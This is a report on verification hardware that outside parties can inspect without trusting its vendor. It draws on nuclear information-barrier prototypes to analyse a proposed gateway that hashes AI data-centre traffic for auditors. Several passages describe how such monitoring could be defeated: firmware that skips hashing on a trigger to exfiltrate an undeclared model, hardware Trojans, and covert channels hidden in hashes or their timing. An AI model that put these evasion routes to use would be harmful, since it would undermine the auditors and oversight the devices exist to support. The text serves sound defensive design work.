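# Verification hardware that an auditor can inspect without trusting its vendor

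## Why the checking device must itself be checked

Verification hardware is equipment that sits inside one party's facility and gives an outside party evidence of what happens there. Most of the early work comes from nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia looked for ways to confirm that a sealed canister held weapons plutonium without revealing secrets about the weapon it came from. In recent years, researchers have proposed comparable equipment for the data centres that train and run AI models, in case states or regulators agree on limits and want to check that operators keep to them. Somebody has to design and build this equipment, and the inspected party has custody of it while it is in use, so neither side has an obvious reason to trust its output.

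*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies one such device, a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of the traffic passing through it, a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly find different data that match it. The auditor receives the hashes, and the operator has to store the traffic. Later the auditor picks some hashes, and the operator sends the corresponding data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data against the jobs the operator declared, without showing them to the auditor. Because the operator handed over the hashes in advance, it cannot feasibly substitute other data afterwards. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment.

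The auditor does not need to challenge every record. If a share *p* of the records is false, then *k* random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges expose the misreporting with 96% probability, however much traffic there was. But the formula assumes that every packet leaving the building went through the gateway, and that every hash came from the traffic that crossed the wire. Guards and cameras can help with the first assumption, but the second depends on the gateway.

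### What each side fears

In AI verification, the "prover" is the operator, whose conduct is in question, and the "verifier" is the auditor. In nuclear papers, the prover is the "host" and the verifier is the "inspector" or "monitoring party". A treaty between two states usually makes each the prover at home and the verifier abroad. The vendor is whoever designed, made or supplied the device, and may be under either side's influence.

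The verifier's main worry is a hidden switch, which *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) described as a feature that lets an adversary make equipment perform correctly during testing but give altered results in actual use. In the gateway, it could be a few lines of firmware (the software built into a device) that skip the hashing step for any packet containing a certain string of bytes. The operator could then send an undeclared model out of the building in packets containing that string, and the auditor would still receive an orderly list of hashes for everything else.

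Testing the gateway harder does not solve this. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, pointed out that a functional test finds such a feature only if the host supplies the trigger. *VeriChat* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for hardware security, gives a worked example in which a block of encryption circuitry from an outside supplier includes a small circuit that recognises three particular bytes in a row and then leaks the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles. Such a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture is called a hardware Trojan. On a link carrying 100 gigabits of random data per second, a given three-byte sequence turns up about once a millisecond, so a tester might well trigger this Trojan by accident. A sixteen-byte trigger would take tens of billions of times the age of the universe to appear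 by chance on the same link, and it needs hardly any more circuitry.

The prover worries about a hidden channel. In one placement that Cankaya and colleagues describe, the data centre decrypts its traffic before it reaches the gateway, so the gateway can read customers' requests and the model's answers. It may send only hashes to the auditor, but hashes and encrypted text both look like random noise. A rigged gateway could replace every thousandth hash with an encrypted piece of a customer's conversation, and an auditor who was part of the scheme would never challenge those records. It could also leave the hashes unchanged and encode information in the timing of each one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add the risk of sabotage, and a device that carries all of a data centre's outside traffic would be a good place to attempt it.

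Residual doubt about the device can defeat the purpose of the inspection. For the nuclear case, Geelhood and colleagues argued that if the monitoring party cannot establish that the measuring system is credible, it would do better to trust the host's word about the canisters, which is much cheaper than trusting the host's word about the machine that measures them. The same applies to an auditor who has only the operator's assurance that the gateway reports accurately.

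### Authentication and certification

Nuclear specialists call the verifier's reassurance authentication and the prover's certification. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) defines authentication as the process by which the monitoring party "gains appropriate confidence" that what a monitoring system reports reflects the true state of the item. Through certification, the prover makes sure that the equipment will not divulge secrets and meets every other condition for running in the building, including safety. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, reduces both to a single test of whether the equipment has the agreed functions and no others.

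The meaning of "authentication" varies. Kouzes and colleagues noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies the term to data and uses "vulnerability assessment" for equipment. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, uses "authentication" for both, so it also covers whether the data came from the right device, in the right time window, without later alteration. The wider sense is the useful one for the gateway, because an uncompromised device is little help if somebody edits the hashes on their way to the auditor.

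In principle, authentication and certification are compatible. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) compared the design principles that serve each process and found them nearly identical. Both sides want a simple, fully documented device, and neither accepts a "black box" from the other side that it does not fully understand.

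A private inspection of the gateway reassures only whichever side, auditor or operator, inspected it last. Suppose the auditor's engineers build the gateway, test it in their own laboratory and deliver it. The operator's security staff will not connect an unexamined box to decrypted customer traffic, so they take it apart, in private because they would rather not show what they look for. The auditor then no longer knows what is inside. If the auditor takes the gateway away for a second private inspection, the operator no longer knows what is inside either. MacArthur and colleagues present this problem on a slide headed "Who gets it last?"

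A gateway becomes harder to inspect once it has handled real traffic, because its memory may hold fragments of that traffic. One of the verifier's strongest methods is to take a randomly chosen unit to its own laboratory and dismantle it, but Tolk's 2007 rules exclude this for any system that has measured a sensitive item. They also reserve unsupervised access to certified equipment for trusted personnel. The auditor most needs to dismantle a gateway that has spent six months in the operator's building, but the operator cannot release that unit.

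Secrecy also reduces the evidence an inspector can see. In nuclear inspections, an information barrier is a device that processes secret measurements internally and displays only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. It hides the weapon's secrets from the inspector, but it also hides most of what could confirm the host's declaration. Hashes have the same limitation. The operator can tolerate them because they disclose nothing about the traffic, which is also why the auditor cannot tell a true hash from a false one by looking at it.

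MacArthur and colleagues observed that the host demands total confidence in certification, while the monitoring party must settle for "appropriate" confidence in authentication. Kouzes and colleagues expected the cost of authentication to climb ever more steeply as confidence rises, without confidence ever reaching 100%. MacArthur and colleagues thought the imbalance between the parties would even out because they usually swap roles at the next inspection and either can veto the design. Both factors should still apply in a treaty between two AI powers. They look weaker when a national regulator audits a company, because the regulator never has to open its own data centre in return and the company may have no veto.

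### What a claim about the device rests on

A trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Its size is easy to underestimate. The claim "every outgoing packet gets a true hash" depends on the gateway's optical receivers, its packet processor, its hash processor, the firmware on both processors, the compiler that turned source code into that firmware, and the enclosure that prevents physical access to all of it. If the gateway runs a general-purpose operating system, the claim depends on that too. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that, despite decades of scrutiny, people found more than a thousand security vulnerabilities in it within a few recent years.

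By contrast, the claim that nothing except hashes reaches the auditor depends mostly on the outgoing link and anything that can influence the signal on it. It therefore makes sense to ask which party relies on each component and for what. Cankaya and colleagues mark this on their design drawings.

Because the gateway is in the operator's building, the auditor also has to consider whether someone could tamper with it between visits. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) distinguishes tamper-resistant hardware, which makes interference slow and costly, from tamper-evident hardware, which makes interference hard to hide. It describes both as very difficult to achieve against a state that is willing to spend time and money. Even a perfect seal can show only that nothing has changed since it was applied, so it cannot reveal a Trojan that was already in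 the chip.

### What it means not to trust the vendor

In ordinary computer security, the buyer relies on the manufacturer. The manufacturer signs the firmware, publishes its correct hash and pays a laboratory for a certificate, and the buyer checks the signature. Trusted execution environments, the protected areas inside a processor that run code shielded from the machine's owner, work this way. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes them as fast but dependent on trust in the hardware vendor. Remote attestation, in which a device uses a secret key in its hardware to sign a statement about the software it is running, also depends on that trust.

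The vendor's signatures, test reports and published reference measurements have some value, but they do not settle whether rivals can trust the device, because a government may direct the vendor. A signature shows that the firmware came from the vendor, and it is just as valid if the vendor altered the firmware under orders. The vendor could also issue test reports that hide the change, and reference measurements (the recorded values against which an inspector would compare the device) that match the altered firmware.

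The US Congress is considering a public example of government direction, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March 2026 that defines this as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism" or a physical one, with on-site audits among the options. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in mid-November the bill was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence act. It also relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement the tracking. The bill's purpose is to stop smuggling, but a foreign buyer can read it as evidence that a supplier is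 able to add functions when its government asks. If the order were secret, the buyer would have no text to examine.

A certificate can also be wrong even when it is issued in good faith. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component meant to guard cryptographic keys, despite its high security certification.

"The vendor" is usually several firms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel as examples of companies along the supply chain, any of which could introduce a vulnerability into an AI chip. Much hardware security research treats the factory as suspect but the designer as honest. Baker and colleagues do not assume the designer is honest, so an inspector must show both that the chip matches its published design and that the design contains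 no backdoor. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the countermeasures from design through manufacture and concludes that no single one gives sufficient protection.

### Whose equipment it is

How much inspection a piece of equipment needs depends on who relies on it and who has had sole access to it. The computer in the auditor's office that stores the hashes is an easy case because only the auditor relies on it. The auditor can buy it from suppliers it trusts, or run the same computation on machines from several suppliers and compare the answers. The operator cares only about what reaches that computer.

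The operator's archive of raw traffic is nearly as easy for the auditor, because altered data would not match the hashes. Prover-owned hardware is much harder to deal with when the verifier has to believe what it reports, for instance when the operator's own AI chips sign statements about the jobs they ran. Baker and colleagues say strong hardware checks are most needed when the prover operates equipment from suppliers the verifier does not trust. Such chips would probably meet both conditions.

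Legal ownership is a poor guide to whether a device can be trusted. Brotz classifies equipment as "host-provided" or "monitor-provided" according to which party last had sole control of it, even if it was bought off the shelf. A gateway that the auditor chose and paid for therefore counts as host-provided after one unsupervised night in the operator's storeroom. Tolk recommends buying equipment anonymously, which makes it harder for an adversary to tamper with the particular units an inspector will use but doesn't protect against a backdoor that the maker put into every unit.

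The gateway is especially hard to check because both sides depend on it at the same time. Each would have to inspect the same processors to its own satisfaction, and then accept that the other side had done so too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that two rival blocs could share the burden by passing everything through two chips built to the same specification, one from each bloc, so that each chip blocks the use of a backdoor in the other. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey by Ilhan and colleagues as their reason for arranging the gateway so that the two parties never have to trust the same processor.

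## Design rules that make equipment easy to inspect

Much of the practical advice on inspectable equipment comes from a plan for a plutonium store at Mayak in Russia. Russia was going to build the measuring instruments that American inspectors would rely on. In 2001, Geelhood and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described how to design such instruments so that inspectors could authenticate them. They concluded that this required complete openness about the hardware and software. Most of their rules concern circuit boards and firmware in general, so they apply equally to the gateway that hashes a data centre's traffic.

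### Few parts and few functions

Equipment should contain only what its task requires. The inspector can then match each item on the parts list to an agreed function and ask for an explanation of any part that has none. Kouzes and colleagues noted that the cost of authentication rises with the number of functions and with the interactions between components, so unneeded functions are "extremely expensive".

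Geelhood and colleagues wanted designers to leave out functions the equipment doesn't need, even in the backup power supply. If the design doesn't need a power supply that can communicate, the designer should choose one that can't. They preferred one computer to several, and a program that starts by itself to one that needs an operating system. They allowed only one compiler per programming language, because they expected the inspectors' work to grow as some power of the number of compilers.

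Equipment designed for easy inspection gives up some performance and convenience. Kouzes and colleagues thought an older processor might be preferable to a faster one with many unnecessary features. Designers may also have to build equipment they would otherwise buy. Polack, Brubaker and colleagues observed in *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (2020) that commercial radiation detectors with limited functions might have been acceptable twenty years earlier, but that most now come with smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer.

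Simplicity does not by itself protect the prover's secrets. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, point out that designers of information barriers have worked from rules of thumb such as simplicity, with no underlying theory. They propose measuring the mutual information between the secret X and the displayed result Y:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

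This is the average number of bits that seeing Y reveals about X. The host cannot know what the inspector already believes, so the proposed metric is the highest value over all possible prior beliefs. In the paper's example, a container held a declared isotope and one of two others. The secret was which of the two it held, which is at most one bit of information. The display showed only "valid" or "invalid", but with a badly chosen acceptance range it could reveal nearly 0.8 bits. An inspector who had narrowed the possibilities to a genuine item with one isotope and a fake with the other would learn the isotope from the result.

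### No spare memory, ports or radio

Unused ports can let in the signal that triggers a hidden switch. Unused memory can hold unexamined software or copies of secret data. Geelhood and colleagues therefore wanted memory chips no larger than the equipment needs. If only a larger chip is available, the designer can disconnect the address lines that reach the surplus, or fill the surplus with a value that forces anyone writing there to erase a whole block first.

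One recommendation for ports is to wire unused lines to ground so that no other component can take control of them. An inspector can confirm the grounding with a meter. If the designer only switches the port off in software, the inspector has to trust the software.

The enclosure should block radio signals in both directions, and Geelhood and colleagues suggested testing the detector's immunity to them with a radar gun. They also worried that an operator could send the software a message by varying the length of a button press, so the button should set a small circuit that gives the same signal however long the press lasts.

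Removing functions sometimes conflicts with keeping the number of parts low. The small computers of the time came with connectors for floppy and hard disks. A designer could ground their lines and add a card to drive the pass and fail lights, or drive the lights through the disk connectors and avoid the card. The second option leaves less hardware to inspect but needs software that is less familiar. Geelhood and colleagues called the choice subjective.

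### Logic that an inspector can read

An inspector can trace the connections in a simple circuit by eye. Brotz warns that this fails for programmable components, because a chip looks the same whatever program it holds. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) expected processors to be the most complex components in treaty equipment, and complexity makes authentication harder.

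Replacing the processor with fixed logic helps only if the inspector can find out what the logic is. The factory permanently sets the function of a custom chip (an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC), but the host could order two versions that look identical and swap them. Geelhood and colleagues therefore preferred a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal circuit the buyer configures after manufacture. Their first choice was a type that can be configured only once and lets anyone read the configuration back. The inspector can then compare it, bit by bit, with the agreed version. Where the design needs software, they wanted it to run directly from a memory chip that can be written only once.

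Some chips can be rewritten only when one pin receives a voltage well above normal. The designer can keep that voltage off the board in a way the inspector can see.

Fixing a bug in permanent logic means replacing the chip and repeating the inspection, which is a serious drawback for a gateway that must keep up with changing network protocols. An FPGA's configuration can be read back, but only through circuitry inside the FPGA. A maker who had rigged the chip could have it report the agreed configuration while running another, so the inspector still needs a reason to trust the FPGA itself, such as images of its circuitry.

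### Complete drawings and source code

Geelhood and colleagues' document list includes circuit schematics, board layout files, parts lists with lot numbers, and the firmware for every programmable device. For a custom chip, it also includes the masks, the patterns the factory prints onto the silicon.

Source code is better evidence than an overview document, because someone who hides a feature in a module will probably leave it out of the overview. But the source code is only good evidence if the inspectors compile it themselves and get exactly the program that is on the device. Any hidden feature in that program must then have a counterpart in the code, assuming the compiler doesn't insert features of its own, although a reader still has to notice it. The inspectors therefore need the same compiler as the host, preferably an open-source one.

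Brotz extends this to hardware by checking each stage of development against the one before it. For a circuit board, inspectors compare the schematic with the agreed requirements, the list of connections with the schematic, the layout with the list, and the finished board with the layout. Some comparisons are exact, and the item fails if one bit differs from the trusted copy. Others are functional, and inspectors must judge whether two different designs describe the same behavior. Functional comparisons leave more doubt, and Brotz notes that the tools for them often do not exist. He suggests testing such tools on matching designs and on deliberately altered ones, and counting how often they are right.

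*Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* (Benz, Tolk and MacDougall, 2017) draws on an existing international standard for evaluating the security of IT equipment. Rival parties might accept a known standard more easily than a document list that one of them wrote.

Full disclosure is hard on suppliers, who may regard their code as a trade secret. Geelhood and colleagues thought that buying software without its source code would save a little time or money at first but later require a huge effort to work out what the software does.

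### Construction left in view

Drawings are more useful when the inspector can compare them with the equipment. Geelhood and colleagues required printed circuit boards because tracing hand-wired connections with a meter would use up the short time allowed for a joint inspection. They preferred boards with only two layers of conductors, one on each face, so that photographs of both sides show every connection. They wanted designers to avoid ball-grid packages, in which the chip covers its own solder joints, and to leave manufacturers' names and part numbers visible. With such a board, an inspector can lay a photograph over the layout file and look for an extra track or component.

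The same reasoning counts against laptops, which are so compact that taking one apart may damage it. A computer on a single open board is easier to examine. Polack and colleagues describe a more recent radiation portal monitor with two-layer boards, chosen so that inspectors could examine them by eye and by X-ray.

Geelhood and colleagues wanted to put the chips that inspectors would remove at random for examination in sockets, and to solder the other chips in place so that nobody could swap them quickly.

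These rules make equipment larger and slower. The extra size was not a concern in a plutonium store, but slower equipment is a serious problem on a data centre's main links.

### Parts that either side can buy

If a component is on general sale, inspectors can buy their own and compare it with the one in the device to see whether the host substituted a special version. Because of this, Geelhood and colleagues allowed one exception to their demand for source code. They would accept a processor with undisclosed internal code if that code was part of the chip's physical mask, the equipment's designer could not change it without destroying the chip, and the chip had a mass market.

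Popular parts tend to be general-purpose, so they bring back unneeded functions that a designer is trying to remove. They also go out of production. Geelhood and colleagues advised buying enough spares for the equipment's whole life, allowing for the many that random inspections would use up.

### Separate modules with few connections

Inspectors can examine a large system piece by piece if its designer has divided it into modules. Polack and colleagues propose three principles: each module has its own controls, each has a simple function with defined inputs and outputs, and data flow through the chain of modules in only one direction. An inspector can then test a module separately with ordinary laboratory instruments. One-way flow also prevents a processor at the end of the chain, where the sensitive data come together, from sending a trigger back to the detector.

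In Polack and colleagues' design for radiation detectors, a histogram builder sits in front of the processor and counts pulses in a small number of energy ranges, which the parties set with physical controls on the module. In their slides, the researchers describe a planned prototype with 16 adjustable channels that would release the counts only when the measurement was over. The parties could then use a commercial processor that neither fully trusts, because it would receive very little information and control nothing before it in the chain. In 2020 this was still a plan, and the researchers said they needed prototypes to test whether the benefits were real.

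Dividing the system also lets the parties split the work of supplying it. Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, identify the modules that matter most to each side and propose a way for one party to supply such a module and the other to still trust it. They intended this to work even for complex programmable components and thought it might be a major breakthrough. Polack and colleagues suggest a simple version, in which the parties supply alternating modules so that each controls the inputs and outputs of the other's modules.

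Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway in which the hash processor belongs to the auditor, and the operator controls a separate stage that re-times the hashes before they leave the gateway.

Extra modules are worthwhile only if they are simpler than what they isolate. Geelhood and colleagues criticised a demonstration for using a separate computer to make the final pass-or-fail decision. If that step had run on an existing computer, inspectors would not have had to inspect another machine, its startup firmware and its operating system. Kouzes and colleagues add that modules that work alone may fail when connected, so inspectors also have to test the assembled system.

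### Known inputs and test points

In a functional test, the inspector supplies an input whose correct output is known. For a radiation detector, this is usually a reference source. Kouzes and colleagues also recommended recorded or simulated signals, because they cover a wider range than the available sources. For the gateway, the auditor could prepare packets and compute their hashes on its own computer. The test should include awkward cases, such as malformed packets, bursts at full speed and a power cut halfway through a packet. It shows that the agreed function is present and will find design errors and faulty parts, but it will find a secret trigger only by luck.

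When a test fails, the inspector also needs to see where the signal went wrong. Geelhood and colleagues asked for access to the raw analogue pulses from the detector, and for an external display that could show full results during tests on unclassified sources. They insisted that the equipment be unable to distinguish this open mode from its normal secure mode, because otherwise it could be designed to behave correctly only when the display was connected.

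Test points also create security risks. A connector that accepts simulated pulses will accept false ones during a real inspection, and a connector that shows intermediate data can expose a secret. Geelhood and colleagues recognised that the host might refuse the pulse input. In 2001 they still listed as an open question whether hardware debugging features would be acceptable.

One way to reduce the risk is to make test equipment removable and let both sides watch its removal before any secret data enter the system. Inspectors can also do their most intrusive tests on a duplicate that never handles secrets. MacArthur and colleagues recommend that both parties use the same access points, to avoid a second set of openings, but keep their test procedures to themselves. On an optical link, a passive splitter can give an observer a copy of the signal, and an optical isolator stops the observer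 from sending anything back.

### Open design, visible construction and observable behaviour

People use "transparent" for three different properties, and a device can have any one of them without the others. Its design is open if its drawings and code are available. Its construction is visible if an inspector can see what the manufacturer built. Its behaviour is observable if someone can watch its inputs and outputs while it is working.

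If the gateway's designers publish everything but have the hash circuit made as a custom chip, the auditor cannot tell by looking whether the chip follows the published design. A different manufacturer might mount a standard microcontroller on a two-layer board under a clear lid. The auditor could then see every component, but would not know what the microcontroller did if its firmware were secret.

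Suppose the auditor supplies the hash processor in a sealed box with no documentation. The operator can still put a splitter on the outgoing fibre, recompute each hash from its own copy of the traffic and check that they match. A match is strong evidence that the hashes are correct for the messages checked, but it doesn't show whether the box is storing customers' conversations or will start altering hashes next month.

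Open design and visible construction do not make a device's behaviour observable. Both parties may have studied every drawing and board of an information barrier, but during a real measurement they see only the final result. If a worn component causes a false pass, both parties might miss it. Geelhood and colleagues reported that a demonstration in 2000 showed how difficult it was to debug software behind such a barrier.

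### A server and a fixed-function board compared

Cankaya and colleagues allow for building the gateway from either FPGAs or ordinary network cards. For one link of 100 gigabits per second, the gateway could be either a standard server running Linux and a hashing program, or a purpose-built board with an FPGA that only buffers, cleans and hashes packets. The table lists what an inspector would have to examine for each option.

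| | General-purpose server | Fixed-function board |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Main processor and its microcode; a management controller that can run while the server is off; processors in the network card and drives | One FPGA; small controllers in the optical transceivers |
| Code | Startup firmware, operating system, drivers, card firmware, hashing program, compiler | Circuit description, the tools that convert it into a configuration, the configuration itself, transceiver firmware |
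| Memory | Main memory, drives, and flash chips on several cards | Packet buffer, connection table, configuration chip |
| Ports | Traffic and hash links, USB, display, management network, expansion slots | Traffic and hash links, power, a read-only port for the configuration |
| Construction | Crowded multi-layer boards, usually without public drawings | A multi-layer board with fewer parts and complete drawings |
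| Known-input tests | Test packets check the hashing, but background software can change the machine's state | Test packets check nearly everything the board is supposed to do |
| Independent purchase | Either side can buy the same model, though revisions may differ | Either side can buy the chips and have the board made from the same files |

The board needs about 165 megabytes of memory for traffic in one direction. Cankaya and colleagues consider holding packets for 10 milliseconds to hide their timing, which takes 125 megabytes at full speed. They estimate 200 bytes for each connection the gateway tracks, or 40 megabytes for 200,000 connections. A server with 256 gigabytes has over 1,500 times as much memory as the board needs, and the inspector would have to establish that none of the surplus was being used to collect customers' data.

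The board is easier to inspect, but it cannot follow all the rules from 2001. Signals this fast need boards with several layers, and FPGAs with enough fast connections come in ball-grid packages, so the inspector needs X-rays as well as photographs. FPGAs that can be configured only once are too small and slow, so the designer has to use one that loads its configuration from a separate chip at power-up, a kind that Geelhood and colleagues ranked lower.

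An older, simpler processor would be too slow. If packets average 200 bytes, a full link carries 62.5 million of them per second, so a processor running at 100 megahertz would have fewer than two clock cycles for each. An FPGA at the same clock rate can keep up by handling about 1,000 bits on every cycle, but this requires a wider and more complicated circuit.

The problem gets worse closer to the AI chips. Baker and colleagues consider taps there that would each carry 100 gigabytes to one terabyte per second, eight to eighty times the rate of the gateway's link. At the upper rate, storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every second, so the tap has to sample the data or process them as they arrive. Designers can keep each device simple by spreading the traffic over many identical boards. Inspectors then study one design thoroughly but have more units to track.

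### Inspection planned from the start

Kouzes and colleagues considered the initial design the most important stage for authentication. *Information barriers and authentication*, a 2001 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise argues that authentication should be addressed throughout development, not only after the system is built. Late changes undo earlier work. If the operator wants a splitter on the gateway's hash link, the designer can easily leave room for one on the drawings. Adding it after both parties have inspected the device means opening the enclosure and inspecting again.

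Brotz acknowledges that one party could build the whole system alone and then present it for inspection. The inspectors would have to compare the finished system directly with the requirements. He expects this to be harder and to leave more uncertainty than checking each stage as it is completed.

Early planning is difficult because the treaty may not exist yet. Polack and colleagues note that negotiations are too short for a full engineering cycle, and that the permitted measurements may change during the talks. A finished device could measure something the parties no longer allow. This is their main reason for preparing modules in advance, so that engineers can replace one part of a system without redesigning and re-inspecting all of it.

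## What nuclear inspection prototypes achieved

Laboratories in the United States began building information barriers in the late 1980s, and Russian, British and Norwegian laboratories later joined the work. The prototypes generally measured their test objects well, but none has satisfied both a host and an inspector. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) attributes this to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the measurement.

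### From the detector to the light

Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies. In the simpler prototypes, each gamma ray that strikes a sodium iodide crystal produces a flash of light, and a photomultiplier tube turns the flash into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the energy. A converter turns the height into a number, and a processor counts how often each number occurs. After a few minutes the counts form a spectrum, from which a physicist could learn a good deal about the weapon's materials and their arrangement. The processor in an information barrier instead carries out an agreed calculation, compares the result with a threshold and lights a lamp for pass or fail.

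Early designers imagined something like a filter between the measuring instrument and the analyst, according to *Trusted Processor*, a joint paper by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues at the Russian nuclear weapons institute VNIITF and Sandia National Laboratories in the US. Letting more data through the filter makes the inspection more reliable but can reveal secrets. A machine that analyses all the data and releases one bit avoids this trade-off, but both sides have to trust the machine.

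*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* describes the usual layout of a system with an information barrier. The detectors and the threshold comparison sit inside the barrier, while the operator can reach the display, controls and power supply. Every signal that crosses the boundary must pass through a stage that lets only unclassified information out.

American laboratories showed such a system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012) describes its "security watchdog", which cut the power if anyone opened an enclosure or introduced a classified item incorrectly. The detector systems held their data in memory that needs power, so cutting the power also erased the measurement.

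The moment when a single lamp lights can still leak information. Kryukov and colleagues pointed out that the time a processor spends on a spectrum can hint at the sample's isotopic composition, so their design waits for a fixed interval before it displays the result.

### Attributes and templates

An attribute system, one of two forms the agreed calculation can take, checks whether an item has certain properties. The system at Los Alamos checked six: that plutonium was present, that it was weapons-grade (less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239), that there were more than 500 grams of it, that it was not an oxide, that it was roughly symmetrical, and how long ago it had been chemically separated. The checks took about an hour.

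A template system compares the item's spectrum with one recorded from an item that both sides accept as genuine. It can use a cheaper, lower-resolution detector. Kütt and Glaser put its measurement time at a few minutes, compared with several hours for attribute systems in general.

An attribute system has no secret template to store, but negotiators have to agree on every property and threshold, and an object can have all the properties without being a warhead. A symmetrical lump of weapons-grade plutonium metal of the right age and weight would probably have passed all six tests at Los Alamos. A template is more specific, but the host must keep it secret while the inspector has to believe that nobody has altered it. The item used to make the template must also be a real warhead, because if it is a fake, every later fake of the same kind will match. Inspectors might choose that item at random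 from warheads on deployed missiles.

### How much of each device an inspector could examine

Kütt and Glaser compared the electronics of the main prototypes and found that few project teams had achieved simplicity, although nearly all had praised it. The table combines their comparison with details from the projects.

| Device | Method | Processor | Operating system | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
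| CIVET (from the late 1980s) | Attributes | Intel 186 and an FPGA, 6–25 MHz | None; custom software | Commercial digitising hardware |
| AMS/IB (2000) | Attributes | Intel 386SX at 25 MHz, 486DX at 66 MHz | ROM-DOS 6.22, some Windows | Extensive documents for the inspector; commercial data acquisition |
| NG-AMS (2005–2008) | Attributes | x86 computer; 8-bit 8051 at 12 MHz for the barrier | Windows XP; custom code on the 8051 | Closed operating system and analysis programs |
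| TRIS (from 2000) | Template | 586-class; AMD 586 at 133 MHz and an FPGA in a later version | ROM-DOS 6.22 | Custom programs; commercial processor boards |
| UK–Norway device (from 2007) | Attribute | 8-bit ATmega2560 at 16 MHz | None; custom software | Published schematics and source code; commercial chips |
| IBX (2015) | Template | Xilinx Zynq-7010: two ARM cores at 866 MHz and an FPGA | Linux | Open software; closed board and chip |
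| IBX II (2019) | Template | MOS 6502 at 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in ROM | Published code and card schematics; independently reconstructed processor |

Brookhaven National Laboratory developed CIVET. Its developers, Zuhoski, Indusi and Vanier, reported in *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999) that it had verified warheads and components in various US exercises. Unlike most of its successors, it had no general-purpose operating system for an inspector to check.

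AMS/IB, the system at Los Alamos, used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. Each ran from a program image in permanent memory that would roughly fill a floppy disk. The US certified the system for use on a real weapon component, and the project team documented it as if Russia would authenticate it. White calls the demonstration "very successful".

In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, Glaser described Russian inspectors who came to the US in the early 2000s and saw a green light instead of the weapon component. One of them remarked that the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. This was probably the case described in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, where Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) say they know of only one time the US certified a barrier for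 a classified object with Russian visitors present. The visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

The NG-AMS team bought commercial hardware and software wherever it could instead of designing its own. The team argued that neither side was likely to have rigged these products, because a third party had made them for other customers and people all over the world had tested them. The system used a Windows computer running two commercial analysis programs, which a script operated by imitating a keyboard and mouse. The computer started from a disc image of about 400 megabytes. The final barrier stage was simple, a single 8-bit microcontroller, but it could only pass on whatever answer the Windows machine had computed. White concludes that commercial equipment made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate.

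The UK–Norway device was the first information barrier that a nuclear-weapon state developed with a state without nuclear weapons. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds an agreed value. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2015) reports tests of the device on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with Euratom inspectors watching, and on standard reference samples in 2014.

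The team wrote one version of the software in Ada and another in assembly code to find out which was easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler, while assembly code corresponds almost line by line to the processor's instructions. The two governments stressed that the device was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

Researchers at Princeton built IBX around the Red Pitaya, a small commercial board for measuring signals. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2016) puts the cost of the whole device at $700. The researchers ran 50 one-minute measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 50 more with a little caesium-137 nearby. The caesium added about 7% to the count rate, and IBX reliably distinguished the two cases. But an inspector would have had to trust Linux, a set of Python scripts, a modern two-core processor and a board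 whose design was partly secret. The researchers called the board an interim solution.

### Two laboratories' trusted processors

Sandia and VNIITF each tried to build a "trusted processor", a small computer that would handle the secret data and that both sides could accept. Sandia completed its first in 1999 for a plutonium attribute system called TRADS and used a later version in TRIS. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, describes two computers of the same type in one welded steel case. The "red" computer analyses the classified spectrum and sends only selected messages over an optical link to the "black" computer, which handles the keypad and display. No single fault should reveal classified data.

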